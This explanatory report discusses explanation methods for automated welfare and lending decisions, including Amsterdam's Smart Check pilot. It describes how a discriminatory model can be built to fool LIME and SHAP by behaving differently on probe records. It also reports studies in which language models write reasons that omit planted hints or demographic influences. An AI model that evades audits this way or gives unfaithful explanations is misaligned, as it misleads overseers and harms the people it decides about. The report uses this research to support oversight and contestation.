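The best evidence for these methods comes from developers looking for faults in their own models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to sort online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94 per cent of the test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, the program's accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent. A version trained without many of the misleading words was less accurate on the original test (88.6 per cent) but more accurate on the web pages (69 per cent).

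Ribeiro and colleagues then asked people without machine-learning expertise to look at LIME's lists and mark words that the program should ignore. Each round took a participant 3.6 minutes on average, and different people did the later rounds. After three rounds, or just under 11 minutes of work, the resulting program did much better on the web pages.

In another experiment, LIME's developers deliberately trained a bad image classifier. All its training pictures of wolves had snow in the background and none of its pictures of huskies did, so it learned to recognise snow. The 27 participants first saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten participants trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. A benefit agency could use the same kind of check to find out whether its model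 relies on something like Rotterdam's meaningless language code.

Defenders can also test whether the explanations are faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to models that used at most ten inputs for any prediction and were simple enough for the researchers to know which ones. On average, LIME identified more than 90 per cent of those inputs. This is good evidence that LIME can find the inputs a model uses, but it comes from models that people could already understand. For a model like Rotterdam's, no one has a list of the inputs behind each prediction, so explanations can't be checked in this way.

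### A discriminatory model with harmless reasons

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) tested how a company could hide that its model discriminates, even though it must let customers and regulators query the model. Their method exploits the fact that LIME and SHAP learn mostly from altered records, which often look unlike those of real people.

The researchers first made altered copies of real records, in the same way as LIME or SHAP would. They then trained a second program to tell the copies from the originals. Finally, they combined two decision rules:

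e(x) = f(x) if the record looks real, and ψ(x) if it looks altered

In this example, real people receive discriminatory decisions from f, which decides entirely by a sensitive characteristic such as race, but the explanation software mostly tests ψ, a harmless rule that uses an unrelated input.

They tried this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida (the COMPAS data), 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German credit applicants. The hidden characteristic was race for the defendants, the white share of the population for the communities, and gender for the credit applicants. The table gives results for the version with one harmless input.

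| Data | LIME: harmless input replaced the real driver at the top | SHAP: real driver lost first place | Decisions that still matched the discriminatory rule in the SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Credit applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME always made the same decisions as the discriminatory rule. SHAP was harder to fool, and doing so meant that a quarter of the predictions for the communities no longer followed the rule the model was meant to hide. When the researchers used two harmless inputs, they removed the input that really drove the decisions from first place in only 67 per cent of SHAP explanations for the defendants and 71 per cent for the communities.

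An inspector can make the deception harder by using an explanation method that the model's owner did not expect, since models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Comparing decisions for real groups of people, as the Rotterdam reporters did with scores, is safer still, because the model has to discriminate on real records to achieve its purpose. Slack and colleagues built the deceptive models themselves, so their results show that such deception is possible, not that any welfare authority has tried it.

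Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the experiment on the defendants' data and got nearly identical results. They used much of the original code, so this mainly confirms the original calculations. They also tried a defence that multiplies LIME's value for each input by SHAP's. In their tests, the combined method resisted deception better than either method alone. But they tested it only against attacks designed for LIME or SHAP, and they acknowledge that a fair test needs an attack designed for the combination. An attacker could also hide the role of race by reducing just one method's value for it to zero, because the product would then be zero.

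### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

An office that can choose among honest explanations may not need a deceptive model to defend its decisions. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative situations, such as a developer looking for bugs, from adversarial ones, such as an organisation defending a refusal. The developer wants the most informative explanation, while the organisation would rather give one that is hard to challenge.

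Software that explains a model after the fact can give different explanations for the same prediction. In one demonstration, four methods explained one prediction about one person. The model was a gradient boosted tree, the same type as Rotterdam's, and it used 12 inputs from a public dataset on incomes. One version of SHAP gave the first input a large share of the credit for the prediction, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth input highest. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, a single method could find more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. In another example, changing SHAP's reference group moved almost all the credit from one input to the other, as in the shift worker's case.

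The explanation also depends on the choice of model. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the same diabetes data. The models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but SHAP could give different reasons even where they agreed. On the credit data, for a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. An organisation could, without lying, get different explanations by choosing between equally accurate models.

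Some later work has narrowed these choices. Bordt and colleagues credit other researchers with finding principled ways to set LIME's neighbourhood and measure the uncertainty in its results. Simple tests can also rule out methods that barely respond to the model. But an office cannot use these improvements to choose between LIME, SHAP and a counterfactual, because each answers a different question.

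Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. This is convincing about how to divide a score among inputs. The shift worker's extra 0.5 appears only when both factors are present, and nothing in the model determines how much of it belongs to each. But whether an input affected the score at all has a definite answer. Removing either factor lowers the score to 0.3, whatever explanation method the office uses. An office can avoid dividing the score by reporting such changes directly, at least when there are few inputs.

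They advise letting an outside examiner test the model. To check whether an explanation matches the model, the examiner must be able to submit records and see the results. They argue that this access makes the explanation redundant, because the examiner can test directly for discrimination. They admit that this testing may need considerable staff and money. They also expect interpretable models, such as the one Amsterdam later built, to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this.

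The argument applies more strongly to a benefit office during an appeal than during development. Unlike a bank, the office has a duty to pay people what they are legally owed, and it gains nothing legitimate from a wrong refusal. While it is developing a model, its interests may be close to those of claimants. But when a claimant appeals, the office is defending its own decision, and it has a reason to keep the signs of fraud secret. The same software can therefore be useful to the office's data scientists but unreliable as a source of the reasons in a claimant's decision letter.

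### Why advice on changing a result is weak evidence of a mistake

Even an accurate explanation may not help a claimant show that the office was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues formally distinguish recourse from contestation. A person seeking recourse accepts that the office was right to flag the claim, and wants to remove both the fraud or error and the flag. A person contesting the flag says that the claim contains no fraud or error and wants the office's decision to reflect that.

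An office never knows in advance whether a case involves fraud or error, so it can only aim to flag people whose true probability of either is above the threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues use this to rank what a claimant might be able to prove, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest.

| What the claimant can show | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|
| The decision is wrong about this person | Relevant facts that the model did not have |
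| The decision is wrong given this person's correct details | A corrected record, or disagreement between equally good models |
| The decision would be wrong for some similar person | A counterfactual that conflicts with common sense |
| The score is inaccurate for some similar person | A LIME explanation that conflicts with common sense |

They prove that counterfactuals and LIME get no further than the two lowest levels, even when the claimant's common sense is right. An example adapted from their formulas shows why. Suppose a claimant's true risk of error equals the share of weeks in which their pay changed. The office uses a faulty model that doubles this share up to one half and then brings the score back down:

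p̂(x) = 2x if x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise

A claimant's pay changed in 35 of 50 weeks, so x is 0.7 and the true risk is 0.7. The model's score is 0.6, and the office flags the claim because its threshold is 0.5. A counterfactual explanation could be that the office would not have flagged the claim if the pay had changed in 38 weeks, since the score would then be 0.48. LIME would likewise show that more changes in pay lower the predicted risk. Both explanations are faithful, and they reveal that the model is absurd. But the flag is right by the office's own standard, because this claimant's true risk is above the threshold. The office would make its mistake with a claimant whose pay changed in 38 weeks, whom it would wrongly leave unflagged.

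Freiesleben and colleagues recommend more direct evidence. They would show people the details on file and let them submit a limited number of alternatives to the model. The shift worker could then test what difference the neighbour's change of address had made. This holds the office to its own model, so the claimant does not have to prove that the model is faulty.

They would also tell people how far equally good models disagree. If the deployed model is in effect a random pick from such a set, the chance that it is wrong about a person is at least

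min(share of models that flag the person, share that do not)

This gives an estimate of 40 per cent for the six-to-four split described earlier. An office could answer that it has good reasons to prefer its own model, but it would have to state them. Finally, people should be able to submit facts that the model never considered. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal models, extra information cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions. But real offices rarely have a model for whatever information a claimant submits, so an official would have to weigh that information.

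All this costs money, because the office must train several models, run a service for queries and read what people send. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest a decision means little without such evidence, and that an organisation that cannot provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. They think EU data protection law arguably already gives people a right to this evidence.

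### The case for counterfactuals as grounds for review

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they require only evidence strong enough to trigger a review, not to overturn a decision. The claimant with 35 weeks of changing pay meets that standard. A model that lowers the estimated risk when pay changes more often should be reviewed, even if the review confirms the flag.

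Counterfactuals are most useful when someone alleges discrimination, a case Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside. A rejected job applicant who learns that a white applicant with the same record would have got an interview may not need further proof about similar cases. A flip test on Sara's record in Rotterdam could have given her similar evidence, even though her unpaid bills had also raised her score.

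Software designed for recourse is unlikely to return a counterfactual that shows discrimination. Its advice on getting a better result should concern things people can change, such as their savings, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they cannot easily change, such as age, gender or ethnic origin. If the software leaves these out to make its advice practical, people won't see the best grounds for a complaint.

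Checking one characteristic at a time may not be enough either. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject an applicant if she were white, or if she were a man, but would accept her if she were both. The number of combinations to check doubles with each additional characteristic. An organisation that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the damaging ones.

Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. In their example, a bank refuses a mortgage because its records overstate the applicant's debt relative to her income. She might discover the error if the bank tells her that a lower ratio would have been enough, since she can calculate that hers is already lower. But the bank could just as truthfully give her a counterfactual about something else. It is simpler to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

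They therefore want claimants to choose and test several counterfactuals themselves, which is close to the query service that Freiesleben and colleagues propose. A case worker with legal and technical knowledge would help, because people often don't know which of their circumstances matter. Queries would have to be limited, because enough of them could reveal personal information or let someone reconstruct the model. In the invented city, four queries would reveal the whole model. People with more resources might also use what they learn to adjust their applications, leaving others worse off.

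Huang and Grote assume for simplicity that the decision is fully automated. When an official makes the decision after the model flags a case, as in the invented city, queries to the model can test only the flag.

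## Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model built to be readable

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which new welfare applications its investigators should examine. Rotterdam was already scoring existing recipients with a model made of 500 decision trees, which nobody could read as reasons. Amsterdam's designers chose an interpretable model so that staff could see how much each input contributed to a score without needing software to explain the score afterwards. The city tested the model on past applications, tried it on live ones in 2023, and then abandoned it.

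### One curve for each input

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine (EBM). Like Rotterdam's model, an EBM adds up the results of many small decision trees, but each tree normally asks about only one input. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe how the training works. The program fits a small tree to the first input, then one to the second, and so on through the list, and it repeats the cycle many times. Each tree makes only a tiny correction, so the order of the inputs does not matter. All the trees for one input together form a single curve, which gives an amount for every value of that input. The program can also add terms for pairs of inputs that have a joint effect:

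g(p) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the risk score and β₀ is a baseline that is the same for everyone. The term fⱼ(xⱼ) is the amount the curve for input j adds for this person's value, and fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the amount added for a pair of inputs. For a yes-or-no question, g is usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which keeps the score between 0 and 1 whatever the total.

The city's threshold was 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. That corresponds to a total of about 0.24. The score sheet below is for an invented applicant. Its three named inputs resemble ones the city used, but all the amounts are made up.

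| Item | Value on file | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Same for everyone | −0.40 |
| Earlier benefit claims | One | +0.35 |
| Addresses on file | Three | +0.30 |
| Assets | €4,000 | +0.10 |
| The other 12 inputs together | – | −0.15 |
| Earlier claim combined with three addresses | – | +0.12 |
| Total | – | +0.32 |
| Risk score | – | 0.58 |

The score is just above the threshold, so the city would flag this application. Suppose that one of the three addresses is a clerk's mistake, and that the curves give +0.15 for two addresses and +0.04 for their combination with the claim. The total falls to 0.09 and the score to 0.52, which is below the threshold. Anyone with the curves can do this calculation. SHAP would have to divide the joint effect of the claim and the addresses between the two inputs, whereas an EBM can list it separately. The individual contributions are still partly a matter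 of convention, because the designers could move a constant from a curve into the baseline, but that would not change the effect of correcting the address.

Making the model readable seems to reduce its accuracy only slightly. Nori and colleagues, who developed the software at Microsoft, compared five kinds of model on five datasets. The EBM performed best on the smallest dataset, which covered 303 heart patients, and nearly as well as the top model on the largest. In *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services*, Räz (2025) used Swiss records of about a million spells of unemployment to predict who would stay out of work for a year. The EBM did almost as well as the best black-box models.

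### Fifteen inputs and an objection

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read every application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city adviser in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworkers' screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as the main aim, since people who receive too much money must pay it back.

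The model's 15 inputs included previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, and also avoided postcodes because they can be a proxy for ethnic origin. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee would check whether a flag made sense, a second would investigate, and an employee of another department, rather than the model, would decide on the application.

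The program learned from about 3,400 past investigations, in which the city had labelled applications as worth investigating or not. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. The sample, like Rotterdam's, was far from typical. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice.

Several bodies approved the plan, including the city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. The city reduced the number of inputs and dropped age after the council commented, but in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications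 were fraudulent. That figure leaves out honest mistakes, which the city also wanted to catch before they became debts, but the model would still screen many honest applicants. Open Research Amsterdam, a research platform, later credited the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm, although the council's main advice had been not to use it.

### Four measures of a fair flag

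In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Specialists then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. To judge whether the model was fair, the city had to decide which errors to compare between groups. Whether the model appears fair in the figures Lighthouse Reports published depends on the measure used.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
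|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all who were not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were mistakes.

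The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. The City of Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* (2022) helps developers choose a measure through questions such as whether they trust the labels and whether the intervention punishes people or helps them. Data scientists at the City of Amsterdam used similar questions for a model to detect illegal holiday lets, and chose the false positive rate. The choice of measure affects how serious the disparity looks, since non-Dutch applicants in Smart Check were 29 per cent worse off by false positive share and 70 per cent worse off by false positive rate.

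No model that wrongly flagged anyone could have made all four measures equal. The published figures imply that about 47 in every 100 Dutch applicants and 60 in every 100 non-Dutch applicants were labelled worth investigating. Suppose the model flags 40 people in each hundred and is wrong about 14 of them. The first three measures are then the same for both groups, at 40, 35 and 14 per cent. But the 14 mistakes fall on 53 Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating and on only 40 such non-Dutch applicants, so the false positive rates are 26 and 35 per cent. In general,

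false positive rate = false positive share ÷ (1 − b)

where b is the share of the group with the label. When b differs between groups, equal shares produce unequal rates unless the model makes no wrong flags at all. Even a perfect model would flag 47 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other.

The figures do not support Lighthouse Reports' further conclusion that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. A perfect model would have narrowed all four gaps in the table, including the difference in how many people it flagged. Developers can therefore improve several measures by reducing errors, but they have to choose when improving one measure would worsen another.

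### Reweighting and the live pilot

The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city tried to correct this by changing how much each past case counted in training. In an invented example, 40 of 100 files on Western nationals and 60 of 100 files on non-Western nationals have the label. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have the equivalent of 50 labelled cases. The files without the label are weighted the opposite way, so they also come to 50 in each group. The weighted training data then has no overall link between nationality and the label.

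On past applications, this almost removed the difference in false positive share between Western and non-Western nationals. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. So did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that balancing results by nationality could still leave a smaller group, such as migrant women, worse off.

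In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model, and the errors shifted again. A flag could now lead to a real investigation.

| Screening | Nationality with more wrong flags | Gender with more wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Almost equal | Men, much as before |
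| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The number of investigations rose, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports attributes the rise mainly to a threshold that was too low for ordinary applications because more than half of the training cases had the label. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold. The reversal between groups is harder to explain.

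Chance may account for part of the 22 per cent gap between women and men. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a gap of that size would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women. A difference that large would occur about one time in six even if the model treated both groups alike. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. Lighthouse Reports understood that the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications. The city ran the reporters' tests itself and sent back only totals to protect personal data. It could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

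### What the score sheet leaves out

The disclosed model let reporters build a hypothetical applicant and see how the score came about. If that applicant received the score sheet, every amount on it would be correct. The explanation would be faithful, and it would help someone whose file contained a false address. But the failures in Amsterdam came from things that such a sheet does not show.

The score of 0.58 is an estimate of whether staff would label the application worth investigating. The sheet gives no evidence that the label was sound. The city's handbook warns that developers who try to predict something nobody can observe directly, such as fraudulent behaviour, may end up with a target that represents it poorly. A biased label would also distort the fairness tests, because they count a flag as wrong only if staff judged the application not worth investigating. If staff were too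 quick to find fault with migrants' applications, the tests would count some mistaken flags on migrants as correct.

The applicant also cannot tell whether an input is a proxy. The first model did not use nationality, yet it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. The line for three addresses shows exactly how much they added to the score, but not which groups tend to have three addresses. To detect a proxy, an examiner has to compare many people's scores with their nationality or gender, which the designers kept out of the model. The city's holiday-let team had to establish a legal basis before using such data.

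Reweighting changes the curves, so the same applicant could receive different amounts before and after it. Each sheet would accurately reflect the version of the model that produced it, but neither would show that the amount for three addresses depended partly on how the city had weighted past cases by nationality.

Even if the label were sound and the inputs harmless, the stated reason might not justify an investigation. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) uses EBMs for a very different purpose, but it notes that experts may be unable to justify a transparent model's explanations from their knowledge of the field. It proposes that experts prune or extend the model, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate. Under Amsterdam's handbook, developers should likewise look for a legal, academic or common-sense justification for each input, and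 using irrelevant characteristics counts as a harm even when they predict the outcome. Moving house twice breaks no rule, and the applicant could accept every number on the sheet but still object that an earlier claim and two moves are no reason for an official to read their bank statements.

### The case for the trial

The project team can argue that the pilot worked as a test even though the Smart Check model failed. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city wanted to see whether the model would work and was not set on continuing regardless of the result. The city measured its own caseworkers' bias, which public bodies rarely do before they introduce a model. It also released code and documentation as soon as reporters asked, while Rotterdam had taken about a year to release its model file. This openness is valuable because, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes, researchers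 have independently evaluated comparatively few of the systems that public bodies use.

De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, but could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, Amsterdam's official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot, whereas Rotterdam had used its model for four years.

This is a good argument for testing the model, but a weaker argument for testing it on live applications. The city already had a way to check flags without consequences for applicants. If it had repeated those checks on new applications after the reweighting, it would probably have seen the same problems before anyone faced a real investigation.

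Critics also object to the choice of project. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalled discussing with a colleague what else the city could have done with the money, such as hiring staff to contact people in person. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

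Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, replies that ending the pilot also meant choosing the caseworkers' process, which the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the caseworkers' process discriminated and says the council had always said so. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

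## Reasons written by language models

A large language model can read a whole file, reach a conclusion and write a fluent paragraph of reasons that looks much like an official's. Amsterdam's model could only list how much each input added to a score. Researchers have compared the paragraphs language models write with what influenced the models' decisions, though mostly in tests on hiring, lending and similar choices.

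### What agencies use the models for

Under Nevada's plan, a Google model would draft rulings on unemployment appeals. A draft that a referee approves becomes the ruling the claimant reads, so the model may have written the stated reasons.

Other projects use the models at an earlier stage. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on case notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency, which worried that its caseworkers stayed involved with some families for too long. The researchers asked the model which notes were relevant to the goals in a family's service plan, such as a parent learning to control his anger, and compared its answers with labels they had assigned by hand. They concluded that such tools could help caseworkers notice gaps in their work. But the tools missed developments that take a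 social worker's training to recognise, and staff would most have wanted help with those.

This was a research trial, not a live system. Moon and colleagues also describe work in which homelessness caseworkers saw value in software that summarises case notes, and evaluations of models that extract facts from child welfare records. None of these projects used a language model to recommend whether to pay a benefit. But an official who reads a summary instead of the file will not see what the model left out, so the reasons may be incomplete before anyone decides the case.

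### Why a model's account is another output

A language model generates text roughly one word or part of a word at a time, each time running a calculation on all the text so far and picking a likely continuation. If an official asks the model why it recommended refusing a claim, it runs the same kind of calculation on a text that now includes the claim, the recommendation and the question. Nothing in this procedure ensures that the answer describes the calculation that produced the recommendation. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider genuine introspection unlikely for this reason. They add that asking for an explanation can itself change the decision.

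*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, when it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. This description was plausible but left out part of the calculation.

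A draft benefit letter can have the same fault and still be useful. If it says that the shift worker's pay for May exceeded the income limit, an official can confirm that legal ground for the reduction by checking the payslip. The official can't tell from the payslip whether it led the model to recommend the reduction.

### Reasoning before the answer, justification after it

Many models write out steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. The model generates its answer from text that includes these steps, so they can influence the answer. A justification requested afterwards cannot have influenced it.

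Even the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer may not be what determines that answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) showed this and led to much of the later research. According to Barez and colleagues, the study used prompts whose multiple-choice examples always had the correct option in the same position, for example B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that option even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models wrote detailed reasons for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

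In later experiments, researchers planted the answer more openly. In one, they added a line such as "the answer is C" to the question. When the models used this hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, about 39 per cent. In another, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

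Counting how often explanations mention a hint may exaggerate the problem, because a hint can shape the written steps without being named. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test passed other measures of faithfulness. This supports treating the reasoning as a record of how the model proceeded, but it helps claimants much less, because they cannot challenge a factor that the letter does not name.

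Reasons given with a verdict can omit just as much. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six older models to choose the better of two texts and briefly explain why. They attached invented labels to the texts, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. On factual answers, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, yet it never mentioned the dates in its reasons. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, mentioned them 46 per cent of the time, but its choices still shifted by 37 points. A model that discloses an irrelevant influence may therefore be no less affected by it.

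### One sentence about religion

Planted hints are artificial. A benefit file will contain a name, a way of writing and perhaps a religion, but it is unlikely to contain a line giving the answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether details like these changed decisions without appearing in the reasoning.

The researchers gave seven models three tasks: deciding whether to interview a job applicant (1,336 cases), approve a loan (2,500) or admit a student (1,500). For each task, another language model read 30 of the cases and suggested traits that might matter, without seeing the tested models' answers. The software then wrote two versions of each application, one with more of a given trait and one with less, and the tested model reasoned about each version and decided.

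A trait c counts as an unverbalised bias if it meets two conditions:

1. |D⁺| ≠ |D⁻|, by more than chance would explain
2. share of flipped cases in which the reasoning cites c ≤ 0.3

D⁺ is the set of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with more of the trait, and D⁻ is the set in which it accepts only the other version. The first condition shows that the trait affects the model's decisions, and the second shows that the explanations mostly leave it out. An explanation counts as citing the trait if it dismisses the trait as irrelevant, but not if it merely repeats a fact from the application. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

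| Favoured version | Task | Models with the unverbalised bias | Gain in acceptance, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | Hiring | 5 of 7 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Black-sounding name or affiliation | Hiring | 5 of 7 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Female applicant | Loans | 5 of 7 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Proficient English | Loans | 3 of 7 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Formal tone | Loans | 2 of 7 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Minority religion | Loans | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |
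| Applicant from an ethnic minority | Admissions | 4 of 7 | 2.6–5.8 |

Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often than the majority-religion version. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped.

In one pair, the applications had identical finances and differed only in one sentence about religious affiliation. The model rejected one and approved the other. It discussed the applicant's debt-to-income ratio both times, but treated it as a concern that nothing could overcome in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. As with the nursing candidates, the omission of religion is visible only when someone compares the two explanations.

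A single pair is still weak evidence about what caused the difference, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. By the test's standard formula, the published significance level implies that the answer differed in roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs, with about 220 favouring the minority-religion version and 130 favouring the other. Some of those differences may be random, so the evidence that religion affected the answers is that more of them favoured the minority-religion version.

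The researchers also tested the method by instructing one of the Gemma models to favour certain traits, either secretly or openly. The method classified 92.5 per cent of 80 such cases correctly. It missed some secret biases but never classified an open one as secret. Two parts of the method are less reliable. The altered applications may change more than the intended trait, and the software that checks whether the reasoning cites a trait agreed with human readers only 84 per cent of the time. The software's errors tended to make the method miss biases rather than report ones that didn't exist.

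Many influences did appear in the reasoning, such as a job applicant's distance from the workplace. The reasoning of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open of the seven models' about demographic details. In loan decisions, it would describe an applicant's background as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The test treats such a remark as disclosure even if the background affected the decision, so a low count of undisclosed influences does not mean that Grok's reasons were accurate.

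### What self-explanations are good for

An explanation can omit an influence and still tell a reader a good deal about how a model decides. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much. They gave 18 models descriptions of people and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation, for example whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. Five other models then had to predict what the first model would decide about a similar case that differed in one or two details. They made the prediction once with the explanation and once without it. The measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

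NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right about 80 cases in 100 without the explanation and 86 with it, they have corrected 6 of 20 errors, and the gain is 30 per cent. A gain of zero means the explanation doesn't help, and a negative gain means it misleads.

All 18 models showed gains, of between 11 and 37 per cent, across 7,000 pairs of cases. The results hardly changed when the researchers used the models' reasoning instead of the explanations meant for users. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading them. The smallest models had the highest rates of highly misleading explanations.

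One of these explanations came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in a dilemma about a car that would kill four men unless it swerved and killed four women. The model chose to go straight on and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the genders.

The study also tested whether models know anything about themselves that other models could not infer. It replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for Gemma 3. The drop is evidence that models have some access to their own workings. But about nine-tenths of the benefit came from what any capable model could infer from the case, the answer and how such decisions usually go.

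### How both findings can hold

The two studies measure different things. Suppose that income and rent determine most of a language model's decisions on 1,000 benefit claims, and that mentioning a minority religion produces 37 extra approvals. Explanations that discuss only income and rent will help a reader predict most of the decisions, even though they never mention religion. The gain in prediction can be large because religion changes so few decisions.

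Mayne and colleagues found that changing race, sex or age in an income-prediction task did not make highly misleading explanations more common. That does not contradict the loan results, because an influence of a few percentage points would barely register in a measure that counts only cases where every predictor failed. They say their measure is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. The rate of highly misleading explanations ranged from 6 per cent on moral dilemmas to 43 per cent on diabetes.

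Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found a similar split within one experiment. Their models chose between two options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking them, and then named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers fitted a simple formula to each model's earlier choices, with a weight for every attribute, and used it to work out which attribute should have driven each new choice.

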